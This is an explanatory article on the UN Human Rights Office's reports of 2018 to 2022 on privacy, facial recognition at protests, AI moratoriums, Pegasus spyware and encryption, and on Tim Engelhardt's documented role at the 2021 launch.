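# Tim Engelhardt and the UN Human Rights Office's reports on AI and privacy

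## Tim Engelhardt's role and the reports of 2018 and 2020

Tim Engelhardt is a lawyer who has worked on the effects of new technologies on human rights as a human rights officer at the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), also called the UN Human Rights Office. The High Commissioner heads OHCHR and reports to the Human Rights Council, a UN body of 47 elected states that commissions studies and adopts resolutions. Between 2018 and 2022, OHCHR gave the Council several reports on surveillance, privacy and artificial intelligence (AI). In the September 2021 report, which Engelhardt helped present to the press, the High Commissioner asked states to ban some uses of AI and to suspend others until safeguards exist. OHCHR had developed much of the legal reasoning for that request in a 2018 report on privacy and a 2020 report on technology at protests.

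*Tim Engelhardt*, a profile from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the fullest account of Engelhardt's career. He trained as a German and US lawyer, took a master's in law (LL.M.) at Columbia Law School and a doctorate at Zurich University, and co-founded the Humboldt Internet Law Clinic in Berlin. Before joining OHCHR, he worked at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright, and in private practice, where he specialised in information and communications technology. At OHCHR he has worked on digital surveillance, free expression online, AI and cybercrime.

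OECD's *Tim Engelhardt*, a shorter profile in nearly the same words, lists him as a former participant in ONE AI, the AI expert network of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The AI Standards Hub lists him beside Peggy Hicks, a director at OHCHR. None of the three profiles has a date, so they show what his job has been but not whether he still held it in late 2026. They also don't include his opinions, and his participation in ONE AI doesn't show what he argued there. His only easily found remarks on AI come from the 2021 launch.

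### How OHCHR makes a report

A report of this kind starts with a request from the Human Rights Council. In resolution 34/7, the Council asked the High Commissioner to hold an expert workshop and then write the 2018 report on principles, standards and best practices for privacy, including the responsibilities of companies. The workshop took place in Geneva on 19 and 20 February 2018. The Human Rights, Big Data and Technology Project, a research group at the University of Essex, took part and described the workshop in its *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2018). The group also answered OHCHR's call for written contributions, which brought in 63 submissions. The finished report, OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2018), is dated 3 August 2018 and has the UN document number A/HRC/39/29.

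Readers can trace some of the outside material through its footnotes. OHCHR drew on the Essex group's submission for the idea that surveillance oversight needs built-in "points of friction", meaning continual challenges to the overseers' assumptions. It also took from that submission a warning that people often cannot see the data behind an algorithm's decision about them, or contest how somebody used the result.

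The 2020 report was prepared the same way. The Council asked for it in resolution 38/11, and OHCHR invited contributions from states, UN agencies, national human rights institutions and civil society groups. Amnesty International replied with *New technologies and their impact on the promotion and protection of human rights*. OHCHR's *Impact of new technologies on the promotion and protection of human rights* (2020, A/HRC/44/24) credits Amnesty and the Digital Rights Foundation for the point that facial recognition can deepen discrimination, and Armenia, North Macedonia and Romania for remarks on police body cameras.

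Both reports appeared in the High Commissioner's name, as did OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), which has the same title as its predecessor. Other reports appear in the name of the office, such as OHCHR's *Summary of the Human Rights Council panel discussion*, which covers a September 2014 debate on digital privacy. Neither the 2018 nor the 2020 report names a drafter. The speakers at the launch of the 2020 report, on 25 June that year, were Hicks and Mona Rishmawi, chief of the rule of law branch, and the moderator attributed the text to their division (OHCHR 2020). Engelhardt was not listed as a speaker. Given his field, he may well have worked on one or both reports, but no known source credits him with work on either. The positions in them are OHCHR's.

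The reports do not bind states, although the treaty that OHCHR interprets does. In resolution 73/179, *The right to privacy in the digital age*, the UN General Assembly's member states noted "with interest" the High Commissioner's work on the subject, wording that does not commit them to its recommendations.

### The test under article 17

That treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Article 17 forbids interference with privacy that is arbitrary or unlawful, and those two adjectives leave a great deal to interpretation. UN human rights bodies have consistently read them as a test of legality, necessity and proportionality. OHCHR set out its parts in 2018:

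1. A law must provide for the interference and specify in detail the circumstances that permit it.
2. The interference must serve a legitimate aim.
3. It must be necessary for reaching that aim.
4. It must be in proportion to the aim.
5. It must be the least intrusive option available.
6. It must not empty the right of its essence.

A measure has to pass every part of the test. Police might, for example, propose to record everyone who enters a railway station for a month in order to find one suspect. Although the aim is legitimate and parliament may have passed a law that allows the recording, the proposal can still fail because a search directed at the suspect would intrude on far fewer people. The law may not even meet the legality requirement, since OHCHR regards an interference as unlawful when the statute behind it conflicts with the aims of the Covenant.

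OHCHR took a wide view of what counts as an interference with privacy. Collecting data about a person's identity, family or life is an interference even if nobody reads or analyses it, because the person loses some control over the information. The mere existence of secret surveillance is also an interference. Article 17 covers metadata (the record of who contacted whom, when and from where) as well as the content of messages, since metadata in bulk can reveal more about someone's habits and relationships than the messages would. It also covers people in public places such as a marketplace or a station, and the collection and analysis of what they have posted publicly on social media. It applies regardless of nationality, and a state that taps a cable abroad is still bound by its obligations.

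### What states and companies owe

The Covenant obliges states not to violate privacy and to protect people from violations by others, including companies. OHCHR relied for the duty to protect on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in resolution 17/4. The Guiding Principles have three pillars: states' duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies' responsibility to respect human rights, and victims' access to a remedy. Under the first pillar, states are to use a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. For surveillance technology, these measures include export controls, under which officials examine the destination country's law and oversight of surveillance, and the buyer's record, before granting a licence.

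A company's responsibility exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations, and it varies with how the company is involved in the harm. A company may cause harm itself or contribute to harm by others, for example by giving user data to a government that uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents. OHCHR said manufacturers of technology for unlawful intrusion may also contribute to harm in this way. A company's products may also be directly linked to harm by a business partner, even if the company did not contribute to it. Companies that cause or contribute to harm should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. If a company is only linked to the harm, it may have to use what leverage it has over the partner.

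The main tool is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a company assesses how its activities harm or could harm people's rights, acts to prevent or reduce that harm, tracks whether the action worked and reports on the outcome. A seller of surveillance technology, for example, should complete a human rights impact assessment before any transaction, write limits on use into the contract and periodically review what the buyer does with the product. When national law requires what human rights law forbids, the company should follow human rights law as far as it can, for instance by interpreting a government's demand for data as narrowly as possible.

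The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, and a company does not break international law merely by ignoring them. OHCHR did not think voluntary measures were enough to protect personal data. It said that mass and recurrent misuse of personal information by some companies confirmed that states need to legislate.

### Minimum standards for data privacy laws

OHCHR based the content of that legislation on existing instruments, including the Council of Europe's data protection convention of 1981, the OECD's privacy guidelines and the African Union's Malabo Convention of 2014. It found in them a growing global consensus on the rules for processing personal data. Anyone who processes such data needs the free, specific and informed consent of the person concerned or another legitimate basis in law, and must tell people what is happening to their data. The processor must specify a purpose, limit the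 amount of data and the storage period to what that purpose requires, keep the data accurate and secure, and not use them for a new purpose without consent. Sensitive data require a particularly high level of protection.

People have a right to know that somebody holds data about them, to see the data, to correct errors and to have unlawfully or unnecessarily stored data deleted. Newer instruments add a right to object. OHCHR wanted these rights to extend to information that a system infers or predicts about a person, where it qualifies as personal data. Of these points, this one matters most for AI, because a profile may consist largely of guesses about someone's health or character, and a right to correct only what the person had disclosed would not cover those guesses.

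The law should also require organisations to report data breaches, to assess a new system's effect on privacy before harm occurs, and to design products with protective settings as the default. An independent authority with its own legal mandate, technical staff and power to impose sanctions should enforce the law. OHCHR cautioned that data rights must not stifle journalism, art or research, and that governments should avoid strict rules that force companies to keep all personal data inside the country.

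### Surveillance and blanket data retention

Many countries exempt their police and intelligence agencies from data privacy laws. OHCHR accepted such exemptions only where they are necessary and proportionate, and it set out what a separate surveillance law must contain. The law must be public, and secret rules or secret interpretations of published rules do not qualify. It must describe the offences and categories of people that can give rise to surveillance, so a reference to "national security" alone is not enough. It must also give powers to specified authorities, limit secret surveillance to the most serious crimes or threats, keep it as short as possible and set when the authorities must erase the data they collect. Each decision to put someone under surveillance requires reasonable suspicion. OHCHR called for extreme caution with government hacking of phones and computers, which it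 said should be narrowly targeted, involve a judge and happen only in exceptional cases.

OHCHR recommended that separate institutions approve and supervise surveillance. An independent body, preferably a court, should examine each measure before it starts and allow it only on clear evidence of a sufficient threat. Other overseers should then review the surveillance while it runs and after it ends, with access to the agencies' records. People under secret surveillance are not there to object, so OHCHR also recommended, as the Essex group had, that overseers hear from outside experts who disagree with the agencies and with one another. Once the surveillance is over, the authorities should tell the person. If they cannot, the law should let people go to court by showing only that the surveillance might have affected them.

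OHCHR applied the article 17 test to blanket data retention. Laws in a number of states oblige telephone and internet companies to store the traffic data of all their customers for long periods. On OHCHR's premises, this interferes with privacy even if no official looks at the records, because collection is already an interference and metadata can reveal so much. Storage also leaves people less room to communicate anonymously, and criminals, political opponents or business competitors may obtain the records through hacking or a data breach. The laws cover everyone indiscriminately, and OHCHR concluded that they exceed what is necessary and proportionate. It cited a December 2016 judgment of the European Court of Justice in the joined cases *Tele2 Sverige* and *Watson*, and findings of the Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the Covenant. In its milder recommendation, OHCHR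 asked states to review their laws to ensure that they do not impose blanket retention.

OHCHR gave little space to the case for mass surveillance. Some states maintain that national security requires it. OHCHR replied, in the words of an earlier UN report, that "an individualized necessity and proportionality analysis would not be possible" for such measures. This objection applies however useful the data are, because it concerns the form of the programme. To resist it, a state would have to argue that article 17 allows a government to weigh a programme's total benefit against its total intrusion, without assessing each person's case. OHCHR did not address that argument.

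### Facial recognition at protests

In 2020 OHCHR applied the same test to protests, in a report on how governments use technology against protesters. It cited at least 65 internet shutdowns during protests in 2019 and asked states to avoid shutdowns at all times. It also described spyware that protesters are tricked into installing, and devices that imitate mobile phone masts and can register thousands of phones at once. The High Commissioner backed a call by the Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert appointed by the Council, for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology until stated conditions were met. In the formal recommendations, though, OHCHR asked states only to treat the risk of abuse as a key factor in licensing.

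The report covers facial recognition in more detail than any other surveillance technology. The software turns a face in an image into a digital template and compares it with the templates in a database. It estimates the probability that two templates belong to the same person, and the operator decides how high that probability must be to count as a match. Live facial recognition does this with camera footage in near real time.

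OHCHR's objections fall into two groups, only one of which depends on the technology's accuracy. A false match can lead to the detention or prosecution of the wrong person, and even a small error rate affects many people in a large crowd. A system that wrongly flags one face in a thousand would flag 200 people in a demonstration of 200,000. OHCHR added that accuracy was lower for women and people with dark skin, citing work by the researchers Joy Buolamwini, Timnit Gebru and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. It also acknowledged remarkable gains in accuracy, and further gains would weaken these objections.

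They would strengthen the other group, which concerns what happens when the technology works. A large crowd used to give its members some protection against identification. Police video had already weakened that protection, but somebody still had to recognise the faces. Facial recognition lets the authorities identify all or many participants automatically, and it has to process every face in view to find anyone. OHCHR argued that people who fear identification and its possible consequences stay away or keep quiet. For this chilling effect it relied on a 2020 study by the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, on submissions and on earlier UN and European statements. It gave no figures on how many people facial recognition has kept from a protest, so the effect is plausible but its size is uncertain. At the launch, which OHCHR recorded, Rishmawi said that police who monitor everyone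 in public treat public space almost as a crime scene.

OHCHR noted the EU agency's doubt that facial recognition at a peaceful protest could ever be necessary and proportionate, but did not quite adopt that doubt as a rule. It wrote that the authorities should generally not record participants, except where there are concrete indications of serious crime, such as violence or the use of firearms. It also said they should use existing recordings only to identify suspects in serious crimes and delete the rest immediately.

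### The moratorium and its conditions

Two of the recommendations in paragraph 53 of the report seem to conflict. In one, OHCHR asks states never to use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly. In the other, it asks for a moratorium on facial recognition "in the context of peaceful assemblies", which implies that use may later resume. The most natural reading is that the ban is permanent for peaceful participants and the moratorium covers all other uses at a protest, above all the search for suspects in serious crimes, though OHCHR does not say this explicitly.

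The moratorium is to last at least until the authorities can demonstrate that they comply with privacy and data protection standards and that the technology has no significant accuracy problems or discriminatory effects. States also have to meet five further conditions:

1. They conduct human rights due diligence before they deploy the technology and for as long as they use it.
2. They set up effective, independent and impartial oversight, for example by a data protection authority, and consider requiring an independent body's authorisation before use at an assembly.
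3. They pass strict laws on the collection, storage and analysis of personal data, including facial templates.
4. They are open about their use of recordings and facial recognition. They consult the public, experts and civil society, and publish information about the purchase, the suppliers and the accuracy of the tools.
5. When they rely on private companies, they request human rights due diligence from them and make sure that data protection and non-discrimination are part of the design.

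Most of these conditions concern institutions, and a government could in principle meet them. It is less clear how anyone would know that it had, because OHCHR did not specify what error rate counts as significant, to whom the authorities must demonstrate compliance, or who may declare the moratorium over. The second condition is also weaker than the 2018 standard. In 2018, OHCHR wanted an independent body to authorise surveillance measures from the start, but for facial recognition at protests it asked states only to consider requiring such authorisation.

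Hicks mentioned at the launch that Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, had gone further and called for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance, covering production and sale as well as use. In the preceding weeks, several companies had announced that they would stop selling the technology to police, and some US cities had barred their police from using it. Groups that had sent in submissions still welcomed the report. Privacy International wrote in its commentary, *New UN High Commissioner report*, that OHCHR had confirmed points from the group's submission. Access Now, another contributor, called the report a landmark, though praise from contributors is weak evidence of how governments received it.

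A journalist asked Hicks whether the moratorium also applied to places such as subways. She answered that the recommendation concerned protests, the subject the Council had set, and that for other uses "we haven't officially called for a moratorium", according to OHCHR's recording. She added that the requirements behind the recommendation, which were necessity, proportionality, data protection, accuracy and an assessment of the effect on human rights, applied to every use of facial recognition.

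## The 2021 report on artificial intelligence and its launch

Less than fifteen months after Hicks gave that answer, OHCHR asked states for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in all public spaces, not only at protests. This technology identifies people at a distance by their face, gait, voice or another bodily feature. OHCHR made the request in its 2021 report on privacy, UN document A/HRC/48/31, along with broader proposals on AI. The Human Rights Council had asked for the report in resolution 42/15. OHCHR held an online expert seminar on 27 and 28 May 2020, postponed the report, and submitted it after the deadline to include the most recent information.

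OHCHR noted that AI has no generally accepted definition. It used the term for technologies that let computers complement or replace specific tasks that people would otherwise perform, such as making decisions. This includes machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. One example is the systems that predicted students' grades during the COVID-19 pandemic, which discriminated against students from public schools and poorer neighbourhoods.

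### How AI affects privacy

The report begins with the data that AI systems use. These systems typically need large data sets, often with personal data in them, so companies have a reason to collect as much as they can. Data brokers acquire, merge and share this information with countless recipients, largely out of public view. A recipient who combines data from several sources may be able to identify people in records that were supposed to be anonymous. Storing data for a long time adds to the danger, OHCHR said, because somebody may later use it in ways nobody foresaw, and because old mistakes stay in the record.

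Those who hold the data can then estimate things that nobody disclosed to them, such as how many people in a neighbourhood attend a certain place of worship and when residents go to sleep. AI tools can also guess an individual's mental or physical condition, or what that person will do next. These guesses are only probabilities, yet governments and companies base decisions on them, sometimes with no human involved. As in 2018, OHCHR treated such inferences as a matter of privacy. It added that AI can affect privacy and other rights even when it uses no personal data. For example, a forecast that marks a district as a likely site of crime can lead to more police stops for its residents without naming any of them.

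OHCHR attributed AI tools' errors to the uncertainty in any prediction, poor data and unrealistic expectations of what a tool can do. It cited an analysis of hundreds of AI tools for diagnosing COVID-19 or predicting its risks, none of which was fit for clinical use. As in 2020, it warned that seemingly small error rates can do great harm at scale, though it gave no calculation.

An example with invented numbers shows why. A camera scans 100,000 people, 10 of whom are wanted by the police. The software recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1% of everyone else.

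- Correct alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100
- Share of alerts that are wrong: 100 ÷ 109 ≈ 92%

Although the system leaves 99.9% of innocent people alone, an officer who acts on an alert would still stop the wrong person about eleven times out of twelve, because almost everyone in the crowd is innocent. Even if the false-match rate fell to a tenth of that level, there would be about 10 false alerts beside the 9 correct ones. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people were wanted, the original system would produce 900 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so only about 10% would be wrong. The same software can therefore work tolerably well on a short list of likely suspects and badly on a crowd. *Citing human rights risks, UN calls for ban on certain AI tech* (Thorbecke, 2021) mentions a similar real result from a 2019 British study, in which 81% of the suspects flagged by the London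 police's facial recognition were innocent.

People who suspect an error often cannot find out how it arose. OHCHR gave several reasons for this, including the complexity of the data and models and the deliberate secrecy of governments and companies. Machine learning adds the "black box" problem, in which a system produces results that are difficult or impossible to explain. Legislators can do more about the secrecy than about the black box problem. OHCHR also wrote that AI systems do not have to be entirely inscrutable, and later relied on this point when it asked for audits.

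### Four sectors

Police and border authorities use AI to forecast where crime will happen and who may commit it, with data such as arrest records, social media posts and travel records. If the police have concentrated on a minority in the past, its members are overrepresented in the arrest records, and the forecast may direct officers back to them. OHCHR said that an AI assessment alone should not count as reasonable suspicion, which the 2018 report had required for surveillance. OHCHR described types of system in this sector but no individual cases. Thorbecke gave the example of a Black man whom police in Michigan wrongfully arrested and detained after facial recognition software misidentified him as a shoplifting suspect.

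OHCHR was especially critical of emotion recognition, software that is supposed to infer people's feelings from their faces and sometimes to decide whether they are a security threat. Researchers have found only a weak association between emotions and facial expressions, and expressions vary between cultures. OHCHR warned that the police could violate the rights to liberty and a fair trial by using such software to choose whom to stop or to judge whether a suspect was telling the truth.

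The best-documented case comes from public services in the Netherlands, where central and local authorities used a system called SyRI to look for welfare fraud. It let them combine previously separate records, including data on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. A court banned SyRI because it infringed the right to privacy, even though the government's aim of preventing fraud was legitimate. This ruling makes the case stronger support for OHCHR's legal argument than the others are. OHCHR added that the authorities had aimed the system at low-income and minority neighbourhoods, which it considered discrimination by socioeconomic background.

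On employment, OHCHR gave the hypothetical example of a hiring algorithm trained on a company's past decisions. If the company had favoured white, middle-aged men, the algorithm would reject equally qualified women, people of colour, and younger or older applicants. OHCHR cited a Reuters report about Amazon in support of the example. It was also concerned about employee monitoring, which had extended into many employees' homes during the pandemic. Employees may agree to monitoring only because they need the job, so their consent is a poor safeguard.

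Social media companies use AI to rank and remove content, and they build profiles of their users to do so. In OHCHR's most concrete example here, platforms had suggested perpetrators of violence and their victims to each other as potential friends, which put the victims at risk. OHCHR gave no source for this example and no figure for how often it happened. It did cite research for its claim that recommendations designed to keep users engaged often promote sensationalist content.

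### Bans and moratoriums

Based on the four sectors, OHCHR concluded that laws should be stricter where the risk to human rights is higher. It named law enforcement, social protection, employment, health care, education and finance among the areas that states should regulate first. It also applied the article 17 test of legality, necessity and proportionality, under which a state may have to give up a measure. For instance, a government that makes welfare payments conditional on biometric identification acts disproportionately if it offers no alternative. When a state assesses a new surveillance tool, it must also consider how its existing tools already affect people's privacy.

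OHCHR then recommended three measures, which differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| Measure | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban, para. 59 (c) | AI applications that nobody can operate in compliance with human rights law | Never |
| Moratorium, para. 59 (c) | Sale and use of AI systems that carry a high risk for human rights | Once adequate safeguards are in place |
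| Moratorium, para. 59 (d) | Use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Not before the authorities meet the 2020 conditions on data protection, accuracy and discrimination, and states carry out the five further recommendations of that year |

OHCHR's two examples of what to ban were social scoring, in which a government rates people by their behaviour, and systems that sort people on prohibited discriminatory grounds. It did not conclude that emotion recognition should also be banned, although two points it made support a good argument for it. It said that a state has to determine whether a measure can achieve its objective, and that emotion recognition lacks a solid scientific basis. A tool without that basis probably cannot achieve its objective.

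The biometric moratorium extends the 2020 proposal from protests to all public spaces, and from faces to other bodily features. It also seems to cover searches of recorded footage, since its wording is not limited to live recognition. It applies only to the use of biometric recognition, whereas the moratorium on high-risk systems covers both their use and their sale.

OHCHR did not define "high risk", and its two descriptions of the general moratorium do not match. In paragraph 45, part of the analysis, it wrote that states should suspend "potentially high-risk technology", such as remote real-time facial recognition, until it is certain that its use "cannot violate human rights". No state could meet that condition if it were taken literally, because an official can misuse almost any technology, so the moratorium would in effect be a ban. Paragraph 59 (c) requires only "adequate safeguards",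 which a state could provide through good laws and effective oversight even if some risk remained. It also covers only systems that do carry a high risk, while paragraph 45 includes those that might.

OHCHR probably wanted states to follow the looser version, since it appears in the formal recommendations and keeps a moratorium distinct from a ban. But as with the 2020 moratorium, OHCHR did not say who decides when the condition is met, so a government that wants to use a system could declare its own safeguards sufficient. The conditions for biometric recognition are more specific and make this harder.

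For systems that remain in use, OHCHR recommended human rights due diligence from design to operation. If this process reveals harm that nobody can meaningfully reduce, the state or company should abandon that use. States and companies should publish the results, tell people when a decision about them is automated, and allow independent audits. States should also keep public registers of AI tools in areas critical for human rights and ensure that intellectual property rights do not prevent scrutiny. Governments should avoid any system that could materially harm human rights and cannot be properly audited. This last recommendation could matter a great deal because governments buy many of these systems and can write such conditions into their contracts.

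### The launch on 15 September 2021

Hicks and Engelhardt presented the report to journalists in Geneva. UN Geneva's *OHCHR Hybrid press conference* (2021) lists no other speakers and links to an audio recording, but there appears to be no published transcript. The main written record of Engelhardt's remarks is UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021), which includes a few short quotations from him but no questions from journalists.

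Engelhardt called the situation "dire" and said it had worsened over the years. He did not expect a solution in the coming year, but said the first steps had to come now, or many people would "pay a high price". He also welcomed the growth of voluntary international commitments and accountability mechanisms, and an agreement by the European Union "to strengthen the rules on control".

Engelhardt was most likely referring to the EU's new export rules for surveillance technology. The European Parliament's *Dual use goods* describes the political agreement on these rules between Parliament and ministers. The rules are part of a regulation on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They came into force on 9 September, six days before the launch, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU: Robustly Implement New Export Rules for Surveillance Tech* (2021). ARTICLE 19's *EU: Action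 needed to tackle spyware abuses after Pegasus revelations* says they aim to "strengthen controls" on trade in surveillance tools, which is close to Engelhardt's phrase. EachOther's *Will artificial intelligence impact our human rights*, an article on a British human rights site, instead takes him to mean an agreement on rules for the use of AI, but no such agreement existed. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the EU's member states and Parliament had not yet agreed on it.

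The timing also supports this reading. On 14 September, at a Council of Europe hearing on the Pegasus spyware, Bachelet had asked for a moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology while states worked on an export control regime. The Wire's *Spyware Like Pegasus Is 'Incompatible With Human Rights'* reproduces her statement in full. UN News does not make clear what Engelhardt meant, and no other source confirms it. But if he was talking about export controls, he may have been answering a question about the surveillance trade, and "dire" may have described that trade more than AI in general. The word is therefore weak evidence of his view of AI as a whole.

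"This is not about not having AI," Hicks told the journalists, according to the Associated Press's *UN urges moratorium on use of AI that imperils human rights* (2021). She argued that governments had not yet built a framework for using AI properly in areas critical to human rights, and cited court cases in the United States and Australia over wrongly applied AI. Asked about China, which the report does not name, she said that OHCHR was concerned there, as elsewhere, about transparency and discriminatory uses against particular communities. She also said that OHCHR's regular budget had funded the report, although Microsoft had given the office money to improve its own use of technology.

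The Associated Press also wrote that the report's "key authors" said naming countries was not part of their mandate and could be counterproductive. The phrase may refer to Hicks and Engelhardt, who were the only listed speakers. But the agency did not name the authors, and reporters sometimes call anyone who presents a report its author. No other known source comes as close to crediting Engelhardt with the text, but this evidence is too weak to credit him with it.

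### How the press described the moratorium

OHCHR's press release, reproduced in Scoop's *Artificial Intelligence Risks To Privacy Demand Urgent Action* (2021), asked for a moratorium on AI systems that "pose a serious risk to human rights". Without that qualification, the request would also cover translation software and spam filters. UN News, the UN's own news service, left the qualification out of the opening sentence of its report on the day of the launch.

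It also appeared in an NPR story, Michigan Public's *The U.N. Warns That AI Can Pose A Threat To Human Rights*, which describes a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems in general. NPR probably took this from UN News, since the two stories share Engelhardt's quotations and one identical sentence. NPR also wrote that Bachelet had suggested AI's harms outweigh its benefits, but in the press release she said only that both were undeniable. Voice of America's *UN Rights Chief Calls for Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes a moratorium on "artificial intelligence systems, which she says pose a serious risk". The comma changes the meaning by implying that all AI systems pose such a risk.

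Other outlets reported that the proposed moratorium was limited. The Associated Press referred to technology posing a serious risk and noted that Bachelet had not asked for an outright ban on facial recognition. The Agence France-Presse story, SpaceDaily's *UN urges moratorium on AI tech that threatens rights* (2021), includes most of the conditions for biometric recognition. Computer Weekly's *UN human rights chief calls for moratorium on AI technologies* omits the limit from its headline but states it correctly in its first sentence. DW's *UN urges moratorium on some AI systems* (2021) has an accurate headline, but its text conflates social scoring with facial recognition and wrongly places Bachelet at the press conference.

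Some campaigners wanted more than OHCHR had proposed. Evan Greer, director of the US group Fight for the Future, welcomed the report but told Thorbecke that governments had to ban facial recognition surveillance because, like nuclear or biological weapons, it was too dangerous to regulate.

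## The 2022 report on spyware, encryption and public surveillance

In July 2021, two months before the launch of the AI report, a group of journalists revealed how governments had used Pegasus, a program that gives its operator secret access to a phone. OHCHR's next report on privacy covered this kind of software, called spyware, along with encryption and the surveillance of public places. The Human Rights Council had requested the report (A/HRC/51/17) in resolution 48/4. It is dated 4 August 2022 and has the same title as the 2018 and 2021 reports, but it appeared in the name of the office rather than the High Commissioner.

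Engelhardt had no documented part in presenting the report. Hicks introduced it to the Council on 16 September 2022, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Concludes Interactive Dialogues on the Right to Development* (2022). OHCHR spokesperson Elizabeth Throssell is the speaker in UNOG Newsroom's *Bi-Weekly Press Briefing*, a video report on the press launch. Engelhardt may have worked on the text, but there is no known evidence that he did.

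### Pegasus and the spyware trade

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus and sells it to governments. Once the program is on a phone, its operator can read messages and emails, look at photos, follow the phone's location and switch on the camera and microphone. Many hacking tools only work if the victim makes a mistake, such as clicking on a link, but Pegasus can infect a phone through a "zero-click attack", which requires no action from the victim.

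The journalists, brought together by the consortium Forbidden Stories with support from Amnesty International, had obtained a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers. OHCHR, citing the *Washington Post*, wrote that the targets included at least 189 journalists, 85 human rights defenders and over 600 politicians and officials. These figures are based on the list and on forensic tests of numerous infected phones. The list included potential as well as actual targets, so the figures don't show how many phones NSO's customers had infected. NSO told a European Parliament committee in June 2022 that its customers targeted 12,000 to 13,000 people a year. At that rate, they would target 50,000 people in about four years.

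Other companies sell similar products. OHCHR claimed that at least 65 governments had acquired commercial spyware, relying on a July 2021 article from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. NSO said its own customers included 60 government agencies in 45 countries.

Spyware also harms people who aren't its targets. The operator sees what others write to the victim and can listen to anyone in the same room. The operator can also add or change files on the phone, and so forge evidence against its owner. Hacking depends on flaws in software, and a government that keeps a flaw open for its own use leaves everyone else with the same software exposed to criminals.

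### When OHCHR would allow hacking

Under the article 17 test, a measure must leave the essence of the right to privacy intact. OHCHR saw "strong arguments" that tools such as Pegasus could fail this requirement, because they give an intruder access to almost every part of a person's life. A phone also holds unsent drafts and a search history, which can reveal thoughts its owner has told no one. OHCHR therefore argued that spyware may interfere with freedom of thought and opinion. These rights are absolute, so a state can never justify interfering with them, as it sometimes can with restrictions on speech.

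If this argument is correct, governments may never use Pegasus, however serious the crime. Yet OHCHR recommended that states allow hacking as a last resort, to prevent or investigate a specific serious crime or serious threat to national security. It repeated the main safeguards from 2018, such as a narrow target, a judge's approval and independent oversight, and asked the authorities to collect only relevant data. It also said that hacking for political or business reasons could never be lawful.

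OHCHR did not reconcile these positions. One possible solution is to treat some forms of hacking differently from others, since officers who get into a suspect's email account learn much less than officers who control the whole phone. A court could then authorise access to the account but never the use of Pegasus. But the recommendations do not make this distinction, and OHCHR wrote only that the tools "could" affect the essence of privacy.

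### Spyware in the courts

The most important court case on Pegasus began in October 2019, when WhatsApp sued NSO for using a flaw in its voice calls to install the program on about 1,400 devices. Rijo (2026) recounts the case in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*. Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of a US federal court in California, found NSO liable in December 2024, and a jury awarded WhatsApp $167.3 million in punitive damages. In October 2025 Hamilton cut that sum to about $4 million but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users.

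WhatsApp returned to court in June 2026, alleging that NSO had broken the injunction. An investigator at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, attributed 23 new accounts to NSO but did not disclose the detailed evidence, because WhatsApp feared that spyware companies would learn how to avoid detection. On 16 October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. She ruled that WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence", though she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. The injunction still stands, but it is much narrower than the moratorium OHCHR wanted. It doesn't stop NSO from selling spyware that avoids WhatsApp, and it doesn't apply to NSO's competitors.

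Individual victims have had mixed results in court. On 30 September 2026 a judge dismissed another case against NSO, brought by journalists and other staff of the Salvadoran news outlet El Faro, because they had not shown that a Californian court had jurisdiction, according to Smalley (2026) in *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*. Their lawyers intend to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. In January 2026 the High Court in England found that Saudi Arabia had directed the use of Pegasus to hack Ghanem al-Masarir, a dissident in London. The campaign group ADHRB described that ruling to the Human Rights Council in March, in *NGOs at #HRC61 Condemns Saudi Transnational Repression Against Dissidents Abroad* (2026).

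### The dispute over encryption

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company that carries the message has no key. This protects users from criminals and governments, but a warrant served on the company will not produce the text of a suspect's messages. The company also cannot check messages for images of child sexual abuse, and the children in those images may be unable to report the crime.

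Some governments have responded by requiring access to encrypted data. They may order companies to build a back door, a hidden way around the encryption, or to deposit copies of users' keys with the state or a third party. Client-side scanning leaves the encryption intact, but software on the phone checks each message before encrypting it and reports suspected illegal material. Apple announced such a system in August 2021 but suspended it after criticism from security experts and human rights groups.

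OHCHR acknowledged that encryption creates a dilemma for governments that have to protect people from serious crime. But it argued that governments had often failed to show that they needed to weaken encryption, since they could instead use better-funded police work, undercover operations, international cooperation and the analysis of metadata. It also considered back doors and stored keys disproportionate, because criminals could find or steal them, making everyone who used the service less safe.

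The argument about alternatives is weaker than the one about proportionality, which holds even if back doors help the police. Undercover officers can't replace the automatic detection of abuse images across millions of accounts, and OHCHR gave no figures on how many cases the other methods would solve. It also suggested analysing metadata, though it had warned in 2018 about how much such records reveal.

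Client-side scanning does not put a back door in the encryption, so it requires a different objection. OHCHR pointed out that it would search everyone's messages, including those of people under no suspicion, and that even an accurate scanner would raise many false alarms, as facial recognition does in a crowd. Attackers could also trigger false alarms, and a government could extend the scanning from abuse images to political material.

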